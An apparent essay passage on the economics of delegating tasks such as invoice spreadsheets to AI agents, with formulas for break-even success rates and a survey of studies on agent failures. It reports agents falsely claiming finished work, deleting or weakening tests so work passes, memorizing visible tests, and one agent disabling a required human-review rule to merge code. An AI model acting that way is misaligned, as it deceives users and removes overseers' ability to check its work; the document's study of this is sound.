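If 16 of 20 spreadsheets are right, the estimated success rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 92% (using Wilson's method, a standard one for small samples). With the 0.25-hour handover and 0.75-hour check, the expected time per task is between 1.3 and 2.7 hours. The decision is easy because that whole range is below the 4 hours of manual work. Even 9 successes out of 20 would have put the whole interval above the 25% break-even rate. If the manual job took only 1.5 hours, the break-even rate would be 67%, which is inside the interval, so 16 successes out of 20 wouldn't be enough to tell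 whether delegating saves time.

More trials narrow the interval slowly. With 64 successes out of 80, it still runs from 70% to 87%. Small samples are especially weak evidence that an agent almost never fails, since an agent that gets 10% of its tasks wrong has a 12% chance of getting 20 in a row right.

These intervals assume 20 separate tasks. Nguyen and Fithian allow for correlation between an agent's repeated runs on one task, and the manager should do the same. If that correlation were 0.5, five runs on each of four spreadsheets would give about as much information as seven separate tasks. Running 20 different spreadsheets once each gives a better estimate of p. Repeating a few of the failed ones then shows whether retrying is worthwhile.

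Any such estimate also goes out of date. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, so a manager who measured 20% in spring and gave up on the agent might well find its success rate above break-even by autumn.

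## What changes when some failures pass as successes

The 25% break-even rate for the invoice task assumes the manager notices every wrong spreadsheet. Real managers miss some, and the firm then has to undo the damage. Suppose, using invented figures, that the manager's check catches 70% of wrong spreadsheets (d) and each one that gets through takes 40 hours to put right (L). The average saving from delegating then falls from 2.2 hours per spreadsheet to about two minutes.

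### The full formula

Doing the task by hand takes H hours and leaves an error with probability 1 − q, so its expected cost is

H + (1 − q)L.

Delegating without a check costs the handover, plus the loss whenever the output is wrong:

A + (1 − p)L.

With a check, each attempt costs A + V and has four possible outcomes. The last column assumes for now that the manager never rejects a correct spreadsheet (f = 0).

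| Output and verdict | Chance | Further cost | Chance in the invoice task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | p(1 − f) | None | 80% |
| Right, rejected | pf | H + (1 − q)L | 0% |
| Wrong, rejected | (1 − p)d | H + (1 − q)L | 14% |
| Wrong, accepted | (1 − p)(1 − d) | L | 6% |

After a rejection the manager does the task by hand and may make a mistake, which is why both rejections cost as much as doing the task without the agent. The expected cost of checked delegation is therefore

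A + V + [pf + (1 − p)d][H + (1 − q)L] + (1 − p)(1 − d)L.

The model by Huang and colleagues also includes the worker's own errors but no false alarms. GDPval's one-try formula is the special case with d = 1, f = 0 and q = 1.

If the manager's manual work is also perfect (q = 1), checked delegation comes to an expected 1 + 0.14 × 4 + 0.06 × 40 = 3.96 hours, against 4 hours by hand. The 6% of spreadsheets that are silently wrong account for 2.4 of those hours. Unchecked delegation comes to 0.25 + 0.2 × 40 = 8.25 hours, so skipping the check saves 45 minutes up front but adds 4.3 hours to the expected total. Skipping it would make sense only with a more reliable agent or less harmful errors.

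To find the break-even rate with f = 0 and q = 1, note that a wrong output costs dH + (1 − d)L on average, on top of the handover and the check. Delegating is cheaper when

A + V + (1 − p)[dH + (1 − d)L] < H,

which rearranges to

p > 1 − (H − A − V)/(dH + (1 − d)L).

In the invoice task, a success saves H − A − V = 3 hours. The denominator is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 40 = 14.8 hours, so the break-even success rate is 1 − 3/14.8, or about 80%. With a perfect check, the denominator would be just H, the formula would reduce to the earlier (A + V)/H, and one success would make up for three failures. Because the check misses some failures, it takes almost four successes to make up for one failure.

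### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows the saving, meaning the expected time saved per task, when each input is halved and doubled separately. The success rate is 80% except in the row that changes it. Before any input changes, the saving is 0.04 hours.

| Input | Starting value | Break-even rate if halved | Break-even rate if doubled | Saving if halved (hours) | Saving if doubled (hours) |
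|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own cost (H) | 4 hours | 93% | 60% | −1.68 | 3.48 |
| Agent's error rate (1 − p) | 20% | 80% | 80% | 1.52 | −2.92 |
| Loss (L) | 40 hours | 66% | 89% | 1.24 | −2.36 |
| Share of errors missed (1 − d) | 30% | 68% | 88% | 1.12 | −2.12 |
| Checking cost (V) | 0.75 hours | 77% | 85% | 0.42 | −0.71 |
| Handover cost (A) | 0.25 hours | 79% | 81% | 0.17 | −0.21 |

The error rate, the size of the loss and the share of errors missed matter far more than the time spent on instructions and checks, but they are harder for the manager to observe. With an imperfect check, raising the success rate by one percentage point saves about 9 minutes per task, compared with 2.4 minutes with a perfect check. Raising the detection rate by ten points saves 43 minutes, nearly as long as the whole check takes.

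In practice, the inputs change together. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, studied how to choose among many AI answers with an unreliable check. On three sets of programming problems, the tests accepted a larger share of the wrong programs when a more capable model wrote them. If the same happened with invoices, some of the benefit of a better agent would disappear. Raising the success rate from 80% to 90% increases the saving to 1.52 hours if the manager still catches 70% of errors. If the remaining errors were so subtle that the manager caught only 29% of them, the improvement would save no additional time.

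An agent that reports its failures saves much more time than one that completes the same share of tasks but doesn't report them. Suppose the agent still gets 80% of all spreadsheets right but reports half of its failures instead of delivering a wrong total. One task in ten then takes only the time for the handover and the manual work, because there is no output to check. Of the outputs the agent presents as finished, 89% are right. The saving rises from two minutes to 1.2 hours per task.

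The calculations so far assume no false alarms, which is optimistic. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source software reviewed proposed code changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They approved only 68% of the 47 human-written changes that the projects had actually adopted. If adoption means the code was good enough, that is a false alarm rate of 32%. The same rate in the invoice task would add a full hour to the expected time, since the manager would redo sound spreadsheets. However, the maintainers judged the human changes to be about 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so many rejections probably called for a small fix, which takes far less time than H. Judging an invoice total is also less a matter of taste than judging code.

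Whether false alarms or missed errors matter more depends on how often the agent succeeds. In the invoice task, a percentage point of either does equal harm at a success rate of 90%. Missed errors do more harm below that rate, and false alarms do more above it, because nearly everything the manager reviews is then right. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, found a strong asymmetry at low success rates. Bae replayed stored attempts at mathematics and programming problems and gave more of the retries to problems that a related model had been able to solve. On the hardest set, this raised the share solved from 14% to 27%. The gain persisted when the check rejected 20% of right answers, but nearly vanished when it accepted 5% of wrong ones. When an agent rarely succeeds, even a small share of its wrong answers can outnumber the right ones.

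### Retrying until something passes

Running the agent again was cheaper than redoing its failures by hand when the check was perfect, but with an imperfect check, each retry is also another chance to produce an error that the manager misses.

If a weak agent has a 30% success rate and the detection rate is still 70%, then out of 100 first attempts, 30 are right, the manager accepts 21 that are wrong, and the manager rejects 49. If the manager does those 49 by hand, 21% of the tasks end up silently wrong. If the agent tries them again, it produces about 15 more right spreadsheets and 10 more silent failures, and the manager rejects the rest. If the agent keeps retrying until the manager has accepted a spreadsheet for every task, 41% are silently wrong.

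Of the accepted spreadsheets, 41% are wrong, whether they come from the first attempt or a later one. Retrying makes the overall result worse because more accepted spreadsheets replace the manager's own work. Iyengar proves in general that, when attempts are independent, the share of tasks that end up right cannot exceed the share of accepted outputs that are right, however many attempts the budget allows. With no false alarms, that limit is p/(p + (1 − p)(1 − d)), or 59% here.

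The invoice agent succeeds much more often, so retries do less harm, but they hardly help. Retrying until the manager accepts the result averages 3.95 hours, compared with 3.96 for one attempt followed by manual work. When the manager caught every failure, retrying saved 33 minutes.

Those figures still treat every task as equally hard, which makes retries look better than they are. The agent described earlier is right on 95% of attempts at four-fifths of the tasks and 20% of attempts at the rest, so after one rejection its next attempt has a 35% chance of success. That is above the earlier break-even rate of 25% but far below the current one of 80%. A second attempt, followed by manual work if the manager rejects it too, would average 10.6 hours, compared with 4 for doing the spreadsheet by hand straight away. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong also rises with each round, from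 about 7% on the first attempt to 36% on the second and 53% on the third.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) observed this pattern in programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write 200 solutions to each problem, accepted the first one that passed the problem's standard tests, and used much more thorough tests to check whether it was right. The share of accepted solutions that were wrong rose with the number of attempts allowed, because the models solved the easy problems early and only the hard ones were left. When a wrong solution lost four times what a right one gained, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested, even with free computing. When the loss was large enough, the best number of attempts was zero. The models are old and weak by current standards, but the pattern depends on the check and the mix of problems,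 and a better model still mostly fails on some problems. In the invoice task, a silent failure loses about twelve times what a success saves.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same trend in mathematics. Human experts regraded answers that an automatic check had accepted and found a larger share of wrong ones on problems that had needed more attempts. AI judges given the same job underestimated the errors.

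A manager should trust a spreadsheet accepted on the third try less than one accepted on the first, unless the manager corrected the instructions between tries.

### People make mistakes too

These figures assume that the manager never makes mistakes. If the manager's own spreadsheets are right 95% of the time, doing the task by hand takes an average of 4 + 0.05 × 40 = 6 hours, including the later damage from errors. Checked delegation rises only from 3.96 to 4.24 hours, because the manager redoes only 14% of the tasks. Delegation then saves 1.76 hours per task, and the break-even success rate falls from 80% to 69%.

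For spreadsheets, 95% may be generous. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reviews decades of research on human error and reports that people get about 1% to 5% of simple but nontrivial steps wrong. In 14 laboratory studies with 967 participants, people made errors in an average of 3.9% of spreadsheet cells. If a total depends on 25 formulas and each has an independent 3.9% chance of being wrong, all 25 are right only 37% of the time. Professional inspections of 85 spreadsheets in real use found errors in 94% of them. Each inspection took several days, so those spreadsheets were presumably much larger than one for a quarter's invoices. An error also doesn't always change a total that matters.

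The same review reports nine experiments in which over 1,000 participants caught an average of 60% of the errors in spreadsheets, less than the 70% in the running example. With d = 60% and a perfect manager, delegation would lose about 40 minutes per task.

A colleague could check the manager's spreadsheet too. Patwardhan and colleagues note that offices commonly review professionals' work and that GDPval's comparison leaves out the time this takes. If a colleague spends 0.75 hours on the same check, with the same 70% detection rate, the total for manual work falls from 6 hours to 5.56, which is still 1.3 hours more than for delegation.

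Whether delegation pays off depends on how many more errors it lets through than manual work does. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on how to measure the time AI saves, calculates a break-even loss by dividing the time saved per task by the increase in the share of tasks with an uncaught error. For the invoice task, with a perfect manager, this is 2.44 hours divided by 6 percentage points, or about 41 hours, barely above the assumed loss of 40. If the manager is right 95% of the time, delegation adds 1.7 percentage points of error, and the break-even loss rises to about 144 hours. A manager who can't put a figure on L may still be able to judge whether the loss from a wrong total is above or below the break-even loss.

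Delegating to an AI doesn't always pay off, even when people make mistakes too. Lijo applies the measure to an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen to be just beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 38 minutes. Those with GPT-4 were right 60% to 71% of the time and took 26 to 31 minutes. So the AI was worth using only if somebody could catch and undo a wrong answer for less than about 48 minutes of a consultant's time, and Lijo doubts that many clients would accept that.

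Huang and colleagues work through a case with an even less accurate human. A clinician read 38 chest X-rays and matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of them when working alone and 39.5% when consulting an AI's output. The AI alone matched the experts in 36.8%. Huang and colleagues infer from these rates that the clinician caught only 9.3% of the AI's errors. The assisted readings took about a third less time. By Lijo's measure, that saving justifies the lost accuracy only if avoiding a wrong reading is worth less than roughly six times the time it takes to read one X-ray. The clinician's assisted and unassisted results differ by only two X-rays, so the example shows how to apply the formula but is weak evidence about clinicians in general.

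The two success rates also need to be measured by the same standard. The maintainers approved 68% of the human changes that had been adopted, so they could have rejected good AI work too. METR therefore divides each agent's approval rate by 68%. Someone who measures p with a strict reviewer but assumes that q is 95% will underrate the agent.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that the manager knows the rates, and that only the average cost matters.

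Checks, like attempts, are not independent of each other. Suppose a colleague rechecks every spreadsheet that the manager accepts. If the colleague independently catches 70% of the remaining errors, the two together catch 91%, and the saving rises to 0.9 hours per task. If the colleague misses the same errors as the manager, the second check only wastes time, and delegation loses 0.6 hours per task. Real checkers probably fall in between. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

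The detection rate, d, is especially hard to estimate. In a trial of 20 spreadsheets with known totals, an agent with an 80% success rate gets only about four wrong. If the manager catches three of the four, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from 30% to 95%. Delegating could lose 2.8 hours per task at the low end of that range or save 1.8 at the high end. The manager can get more data by planting errors, though Lijo warns that planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones.

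Overestimating the agent also does more harm than underestimating it. In an example from Lijo's model, an error takes five minutes to find on average, and people decide how long to look based on how often they think the agent errs. Someone who puts the error rate ten times too low saves about 12 minutes of working time but loses 33 minutes per task once later damage is included. Someone who puts it ten times too high loses only 7 minutes. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent errs less than 1% of the time requires auditing about 300 outputs and finding no errors.

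Finally, delegating can save time on average and still be too risky. With a perfect manager, delegating one spreadsheet takes 1 hour 80% of the time, 5 hours 14% of the time and 41 hours the remaining 6%, whereas doing it by hand always takes 4. A manager who dislikes surprises would want an expected saving of more than two minutes to accept that risk. Delegating many spreadsheets evens out the time taken only if the errors are unrelated. Across 20 departments, the manager would expect 1.2 silent failures and would see more than four less than 1% of the time. But if one misreading of the tax column affects every department, all 20 totals could be wrong. The average would stay the same, but 6% of the time the firm would face 800 hours of damage at once.

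## How often agents' failures look like successes

Suppose an agent attempts 100 invoice spreadsheets. It gets 60 right, reports that it couldn't finish 10, and delivers 30 wrong ones as finished. A benchmark would usually report the completion rate, which is 60%. But the manager receives only 90 spreadsheets, and 60 of them are right, so the success rate p is 60/90, or 67%.

In general, if an agent completes a share C of all tasks and announces a share a of its failures, then

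p = C / (C + (1 − C)(1 − a)).

This assumes that the agent never reports correct work as a failure. The value of p ranges from C, when the agent announces none of its failures, to 100%, when it announces all of them. With the manager's 70% detection rate and the 40-hour loss, the number of failures announced can determine whether delegating is worthwhile. These spreadsheets average 5.8 hours each, against 4 by hand, but would average 3.5 if the agent announced 30 of its 40 failures instead of 10.

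To use a published completion rate, a manager also needs to know what share of failures the agent reports. Rates of misleading reports range from about 2% to more than 80% across studies, mostly because the studies count different things.

### How few failures agents announce

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a set of five reviewing jobs for agents, such as vetting a collection of mathematical proofs or deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. Twelve models attempted each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code. The files for each job fitted within the amount of text each model can take in at once, so the agents could have read everything. They were asked to state what their review had covered.

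Smyth and colleagues used the logs to check which files each agent opened, and counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, agents left out at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 reviews. An AI judge compared each report with the list of covered files. Among the incomplete reviews, 52.8% falsely claimed to be complete and 27.5% didn't mention the gap, so 80.4% were misleading. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

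Agents admitted the gap in about 20% of the incomplete reviews, which is the value of a in the formula. Of the 988 reviews that gave no sign of a gap, 37% had covered every file. That is only slightly higher than the 32% of all reviews that were complete, so a reader could infer very little from the absence of a reported gap.

Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file. The extra misses came from unread lines, not from the false claim itself. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew to look further.

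Honest reports would not have exposed every missed defect. About 22% of the misses came in reviews that admitted a gap, and another 20% came in reviews where the agent had opened every file. An agent that opened every file could truthfully say so without having read them all through. In 17.8% of such reviews, the agent saw less than half of the lines.

Agents that change records can fail in the same way. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and replies that it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty, which the guest discovers at check-in.

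ThinkingBox tests for failures that look like successes by comparing the final database with the one that correct work would have produced. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) used it in *One Success Isn't Reliability* to run 18 models 20 times each on 507 business workflows. The workflows come from shops, travel, car insurance and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. An AI plays the customer or employee.

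Li and colleagues examined how 79,853 failed attempts by 12 of the models ended. In 84.9% of them, the agent's last message marked the job as done and asked no further question. If every successful attempt also ended with such a message, 38% of the attempts that looked finished were right, slightly above the 34% completion rate. In 67.2% of the failed attempts, the agent ended with such a message, had used a tool that changes records, and had received no explicit error from its final tool call.

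These figures probably overstate the share of failures that a user would miss, because an agent can end a conversation cleanly after explaining that it couldn't help. The database check is also strict. In one attempt, a customer asked about a missing package, got an accurate answer and thanked the agent. The customer would call that a success, but the attempt counted as a failure because the agent hadn't put the ticket on hold, which company policy required.

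The repeated runs also show when another attempt is likely to help. Claude Opus 5 had the highest completion rate, 66.5%, but it failed all 20 attempts on 106 workflows, which accounted for 62% of its failures. Kimi-K3 completed 57.4% of its attempts and failed every attempt on only 31 workflows, which accounted for 14% of its failures. Rerunning failed attempts would therefore help more with Kimi-K3 than with Claude Opus 5, but a person who saw only the closing messages and couldn't check the database would have trouble telling which attempts to rerun.

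### False claims in everyday reports

Both teams designed their own tasks, and Smyth and colleagues made theirs demanding because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behavior. Records of ordinary work show lower rates.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 agent reports with the logs of what the agents had done. The reports came from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. In 37.2% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the log or went beyond what it supported. Most of those reports contained more than one such claim, so a user who finds one has good reason to look for others.

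A false claim doesn't always mean the work is wrong. In one session, the agent correctly created four to-do files but reported that the number pending had risen from 6 to 14 instead of 10. An unsupported claim can also turn out to be true. The 37.2% is therefore not an estimate of 1 − p.

Yang and colleagues also followed 286 cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem. Resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes. The median was 5.6 minutes, but a tenth of the cases took more than half an hour. These times include the agent's responses and tool runs, but not the user's reading and thinking. Because the users in all these cases noticed the problem, the times are part of the time lost on a rejected output and don't measure the loss when an error goes unnoticed.

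In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined about 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and from Transluce, the research organization that ran the study. An AI judge looked for overselling, meaning that someone who read only the agent's messages would think the work more complete or better tested than it was. It found overselling in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions, close to the rate that Yang and colleagues' human annotators found in individual reports. The rate in Transluce's sessions was 5.7%. Differences in users, tasks and models could all contribute to that gap.

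Severe overselling was much rarer, at 1.8% in SWE-chat and 0.1% in Transluce's own sessions. Severe cases involved blatant misconduct, such as inventing test results, or serious consequences, such as putting untested code into live use. A second model argued against each severe verdict, and the judge was told to treat doubtful cases as not severe, so the 1.8% is probably a conservative count of the worst cases. Transluce also found that the judge had trouble spotting what agents left out.

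### Why 2% and 80% can both be right

| Study | What it counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Attempts that ended as if finished | Failed business workflows | 84.9% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Reports that denied or left out a gap | Incomplete file reviews | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Reports that denied or left out a gap | All file reviews | 54.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with a false or unsupported claim | Reports from SWE-chat | 37.2% |
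| Transluce | Any overselling | SWE-chat sessions | 34.7% |
| Transluce | Any overselling | Transluce's own sessions | 5.7% |
| Transluce | Severe overselling | SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |

The rate depends heavily on the denominator. The same misleading reviews make up 80% of incomplete reviews but 55% of all reviews, which include those that covered every file. The rate also depends on the task, since OverclaimBench consists of long, tedious reviews that can lead an agent to skip files, while a typical coding session may include small changes that are easy to finish and describe accurately. The lowest figure comes from counting only severe cases, which cuts the SWE-chat rate from 34.7% to 1.8%.

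The studies also differ in whether they look for false statements or wrong results. Smyth and colleagues' main measure and the two SWE-chat studies compare what an agent reported with what it did. Li and colleagues check the result and then whether the attempt seemed finished. An agent can misreport what it did even when the result is correct, and it can produce a wrong result without detecting the error.

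To convert a completion rate to p, a manager needs to know what share of its failures an agent announces. The two tests suggest about 15% to 20% on demanding tasks. If Opus 5's failures in ThinkingBox looked finished as often as the average, its 66.5% completion rate would convert to a p of about 70%. The SWE-chat studies can't supply this share because they didn't count how many tasks failed. They are more useful for deciding how far to trust an agent's report. If severe cases occur in 1.8% of sessions, a team running 100 similar sessions a week should expect about two.

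### What makes unfinished work look finished

Many false reports describe work that the agent really did. Yang and colleagues took 339 claims from cases in which the agent had admitted a problem, and sorted them into eleven subtypes in four groups. Overstated success is the largest group, with 69.3% of the claims. In 13.3%, the agent misreported something it had observed, as with the to-do files. A further group, 12.4%, gives faulty technical explanations, and 8.3% credit real work or evidence to the wrong source, object or version. A few claims belong to more than one group.

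The most common subtype, with 110 claims, is calling a job complete when part of it is missing. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." It had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so it still hadn't delivered the change the user had asked for. This kind of failure is hard to notice from a report because the work the agent can point to is real.

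In another 56 claims, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole task had succeeded. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung when the user tried it.

Agents often have evidence of the problem before they report success. Across 14 models in ThinkingBox, an average of 80% of failures involved a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup that the agent didn't recover from. In one case, an employee asked for more access to an internal system. The tool returned an error, but the agent told the employee that it had updated the access. Passing on the error message would have made this an announced failure.

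Dividing the work among several agents improves coverage but does not make them more honest about gaps. In another experiment, Smyth and colleagues required six Claude and GPT models to use subagents, which are separate agents that each do part of a job. The models covered every file more often, but 83% to 100% of their incomplete reviews were misleading, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's warning that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

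An agent can also make a check easier to pass. In Zhang's example, an agent asked to convert a set of software tests to a new format deleted one that kept failing and reported the tests as converted. Transluce found agents weakening tests or reviews without permission in 14.7% of SWE-chat sessions, with severe cases in 1.9%. In one severe case, an agent switched off the rule that required a person to review its code, merged the code and switched the rule back on. One user's sessions account for almost half of the severe cases, possibly because that user had written detailed review rules that agents could break, so the overall rate may not apply to most users.

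A manager who relies on the agent's own test results has a weaker check than they might expect from the number of passed tests. If the agent deletes a failing test, the same bad output passes, which lowers the detection rate d in the formula.

Training may be part of the reason. Developers reward models for attempts that score well, and a grader who can't see what the agent did may prefer a confident summary to an admission that files are missing. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed such grading for false claims by its model o3. The training tasks may also have been so easy that the agent had done the work whenever it said so. Training would then never have rewarded doing the work over merely reporting it done, and the difference would appear only on harder jobs. Smyth and colleagues tested neither explanation.

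### When passing the tests isn't enough

The conversion from C to p starts from the benchmark's count of right answers, which can itself be too high. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software, counts an agent's code change as right if it passes a set of tests. In the study described earlier for its false alarm rate, METR had maintainers of three projects review 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of its problems. METR estimates that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after adjusting for how often they rejected human-written changes.

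Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60 of 100 problems, announces failure on 10, and presents the other 30 as finished even though they fail. Excluding the announced failures makes p 60/90, or 67%, slightly above the benchmark score of 60%. If maintainers would accept only half of the changes that pass, p falls to 30/90, or 33%.

Not every rejected change is dangerous. Maintainers rejected some for poor style and others because they broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem. A style fault may take minutes to fix, and someone writing a program for personal use may not care. For that person, p is somewhere between 33% and 67%. METR also gave the agents only one attempt, with no chance to respond to comments as a human programmer normally would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the exact discount may be different for current models.

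Newer tests show the same kind of gap without relying on maintainers' tastes. The Brief's *Do coding agents actually work or just trick the tests?* (2026) describes SpecBench, a set of 30 programming tasks with some tests visible to the agents and others hidden. All the leading models did very well on the visible tests but systematically failed hidden tests that imitated real use. One agent memorized the visible test cases in a 2,900-line table, which a user who ran only those tests would accept.

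Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so an agent that solves the problem another way can fail them. METR checked 27 problems where the automatic tests had rejected an agent's change, and found a valid change on only one. For that benchmark, at least, overly weak tests seem to distort the score more than overly strict ones.

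An agent can also give a correct answer while breaking a safety rule. ShellBench, released in November 2026, scores correctness and safety separately on 100 everyday office tasks. According to EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules*, 49% of 53,100 runs were correct, but 9.9% of the correct runs broke a safety rule. That leaves 44% of all runs both correct and safe.

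In one of those tasks, which is close to the office manager's, agents had to reconcile freight invoices, and 40.3% of the 531 submissions failed a safety requirement about payments. Some recommended paying the same invoice twice, and others got the amount wrong. The scoring is somewhat noisy. An AI judge graded most of the tasks, and when it graded 40 submissions repeatedly, it gave 6 of them both a pass and a fail. Even so, someone who wants to delegate payments should find out whether a duplicate payment counts as a failure in a published score.

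### Whether reports are becoming more honest

Developers publish some of their own measurements in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives a rate of dishonest code summaries of 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. *Section 4a*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists large reductions in misleading claims about the model's actions.

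That progress doesn't seem to carry over to all kinds of work. In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 left out at least one file in 53 of its 100 reviews, and in 39 of those 53 (74%) it falsely claimed full coverage. The two results don't contradict each other, because summarizing a code change is a different test from admitting that a review is incomplete. But the 74% is more relevant to a manager who wants to delegate a long, dull job.

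Anthropic's own accounts of its models in use are also mixed. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a summary of the June card, describes internal sessions in which Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models", but it is referring to cases in which instructions tell the model to make false claims, a different problem from overstating its work unprompted.

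OpenAI tried to fix o3's false claims by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but Smyth and colleagues found that 93.6% of the models' incomplete reviews were still misleading. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 also lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in its coding traffic. The training may have helped with plainly impossible tasks, but it evidently didn't teach the models to admit when they had skipped part of a task that was possible.

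The trend in ordinary use is unclear. Transluce found overselling in 54.5% of the SWE-chat sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34.5% of those with Opus 4.6 and 17.4% of those with Opus 4.7. But it warns against comparing the models, because it had only 46 sessions for Opus 4.7 and users gave the models different tasks. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis by Tang and colleagues in which inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the problems developers had with agents. That share could rise even if false reports were becoming rarer, if other problems declined faster.

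## When checking pays and how much of it to do

At an 80% success rate, the manager's 45-minute check is worthwhile because it cuts the expected time delegating takes from 8.25 hours to 3.96. If the agent got 99% of spreadsheets right, nearly all of the manager's checks would only confirm correct totals.

To find where the check stops paying, suppose the manager has already decided to delegate. The check costs V on every output. It changes the result only if the output is wrong, which has probability 1 − p, and the manager notices, which has probability d. The manager then redoes the task for H hours and the firm avoids the loss L. If there are no false alarms and the manager's own work is always right, checking pays when

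(1 − p) × d × (L − H) > V.

The handover time drops out because the manager spends it either way. In the invoice task, checking a wrong spreadsheet saves 0.7 × 36 = 25.2 hours on average, so checking saves time overall if more than 0.75/25.2, or about 3%, of the spreadsheets are wrong. If the manager also rejected 5% of the correct spreadsheets, that threshold would rise to 3.7%. The manager's own mistakes matter less, since a human success rate of 95% would raise the threshold from 3% to only 3.2%.

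The rule depends on L − H, not on L alone. If fixing an error later takes no more effort than redoing the task now, even a very short check wastes time.

### Three zones

The full formula gave a break-even success rate of about 80%. Together with the 3% threshold, this divides the possible success rates into three ranges. Below 80%, the manager should do the spreadsheets by hand. Between 80% and 97%, the manager should delegate and check the work, and above 97%, the manager should delegate without checking.

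| Case | Do it by hand below | Skip the check above |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice task | 80% | 97% |
| Check takes half as long | 77% | 98.5% |
| Check takes twice as long | 85% | 94% |
| Loss of 20 hours instead of 40 | 66% | 93% |
| Loss of 80 hours | 89% | 98.6% |
| Loss of 400 hours | 97.6% | 99.7% |

A slower check narrows the middle zone, where delegating with a check is best, from both sides. If the check took more than about 2.4 hours, the zone would disappear, and the manager should choose manual work below a success rate of 91% and unchecked delegation above it. A larger loss raises both boundaries of the zone.

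An agent can reach the top zone before the manager has enough evidence to know it. To show with 95% confidence that an agent errs less than 3% of the time, the manager needs about 100 audited spreadsheets with no errors. If an error would cause a 400-hour loss, the manager needs about 1,100. A small office will rarely have that much evidence, so it should keep checking work where an error would lose many hours, even if the agent may already be good enough.

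### Deming's all-or-none rule

Factories face the same choice when parts arrive from a supplier. The statistician W. Edwards Deming gives a rule for it in *Fuera de crisis* (the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*). The rule uses the fraction of parts that are defective, the cost k₁ of inspecting one part, and the cost k₂ of taking apart and repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. The factory should inspect every part if the defective fraction is above k₁/k₂ and none if it is below.

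This is the checking rule with d = 1. The factory has to replace a bad part no matter when it finds it, just as the manager has to redo a bad spreadsheet, so k₂ includes only the extra cost of finding the part late. The term k₂ corresponds to L − H, and k₁ to V.

One of Deming's examples is a television manufacturer that tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. Only one or two in 10,000 were bad, and replacing one later cost about $30, so testing would have paid only if at least one in 100 had been bad. With 60 circuits in a set, the unnecessary tests cost $17.76 per television, almost a tenth of the cost of making it.

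In another example, checking a bank transaction cost 25 cents and correcting an error later cost $500, so the threshold was one error in 2,000 transactions. The bank made at least one in 1,000, so Deming concluded that it should check every transaction. But he also observes that office checkers find only half of the errors, or two-thirds at best. If they find half, the threshold doubles to one in 1,000, and checking would only break even at the bank's minimum error rate.

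It pays to inspect either every part or none, because every part has the same chance of being bad. If inspecting one part is worth the money, so is inspecting the next. Inspecting a random sample can't improve on this while the process is stable, because defects in the sample then don't help predict defects in the rest of the batch.

### What sampling is still good for

Deming warns against a "no inspection" policy when the defect rate is unknown. Even a factory that profits from skipping inspection should check some incoming parts to learn the rate and notice when it changes. Papadakis, who applied the rule to several manufacturing cases, also treats continuous monitoring as a critical assumption. Full inspection saved money where the rule called for it, but in several cases the process never became good enough to stop inspecting.

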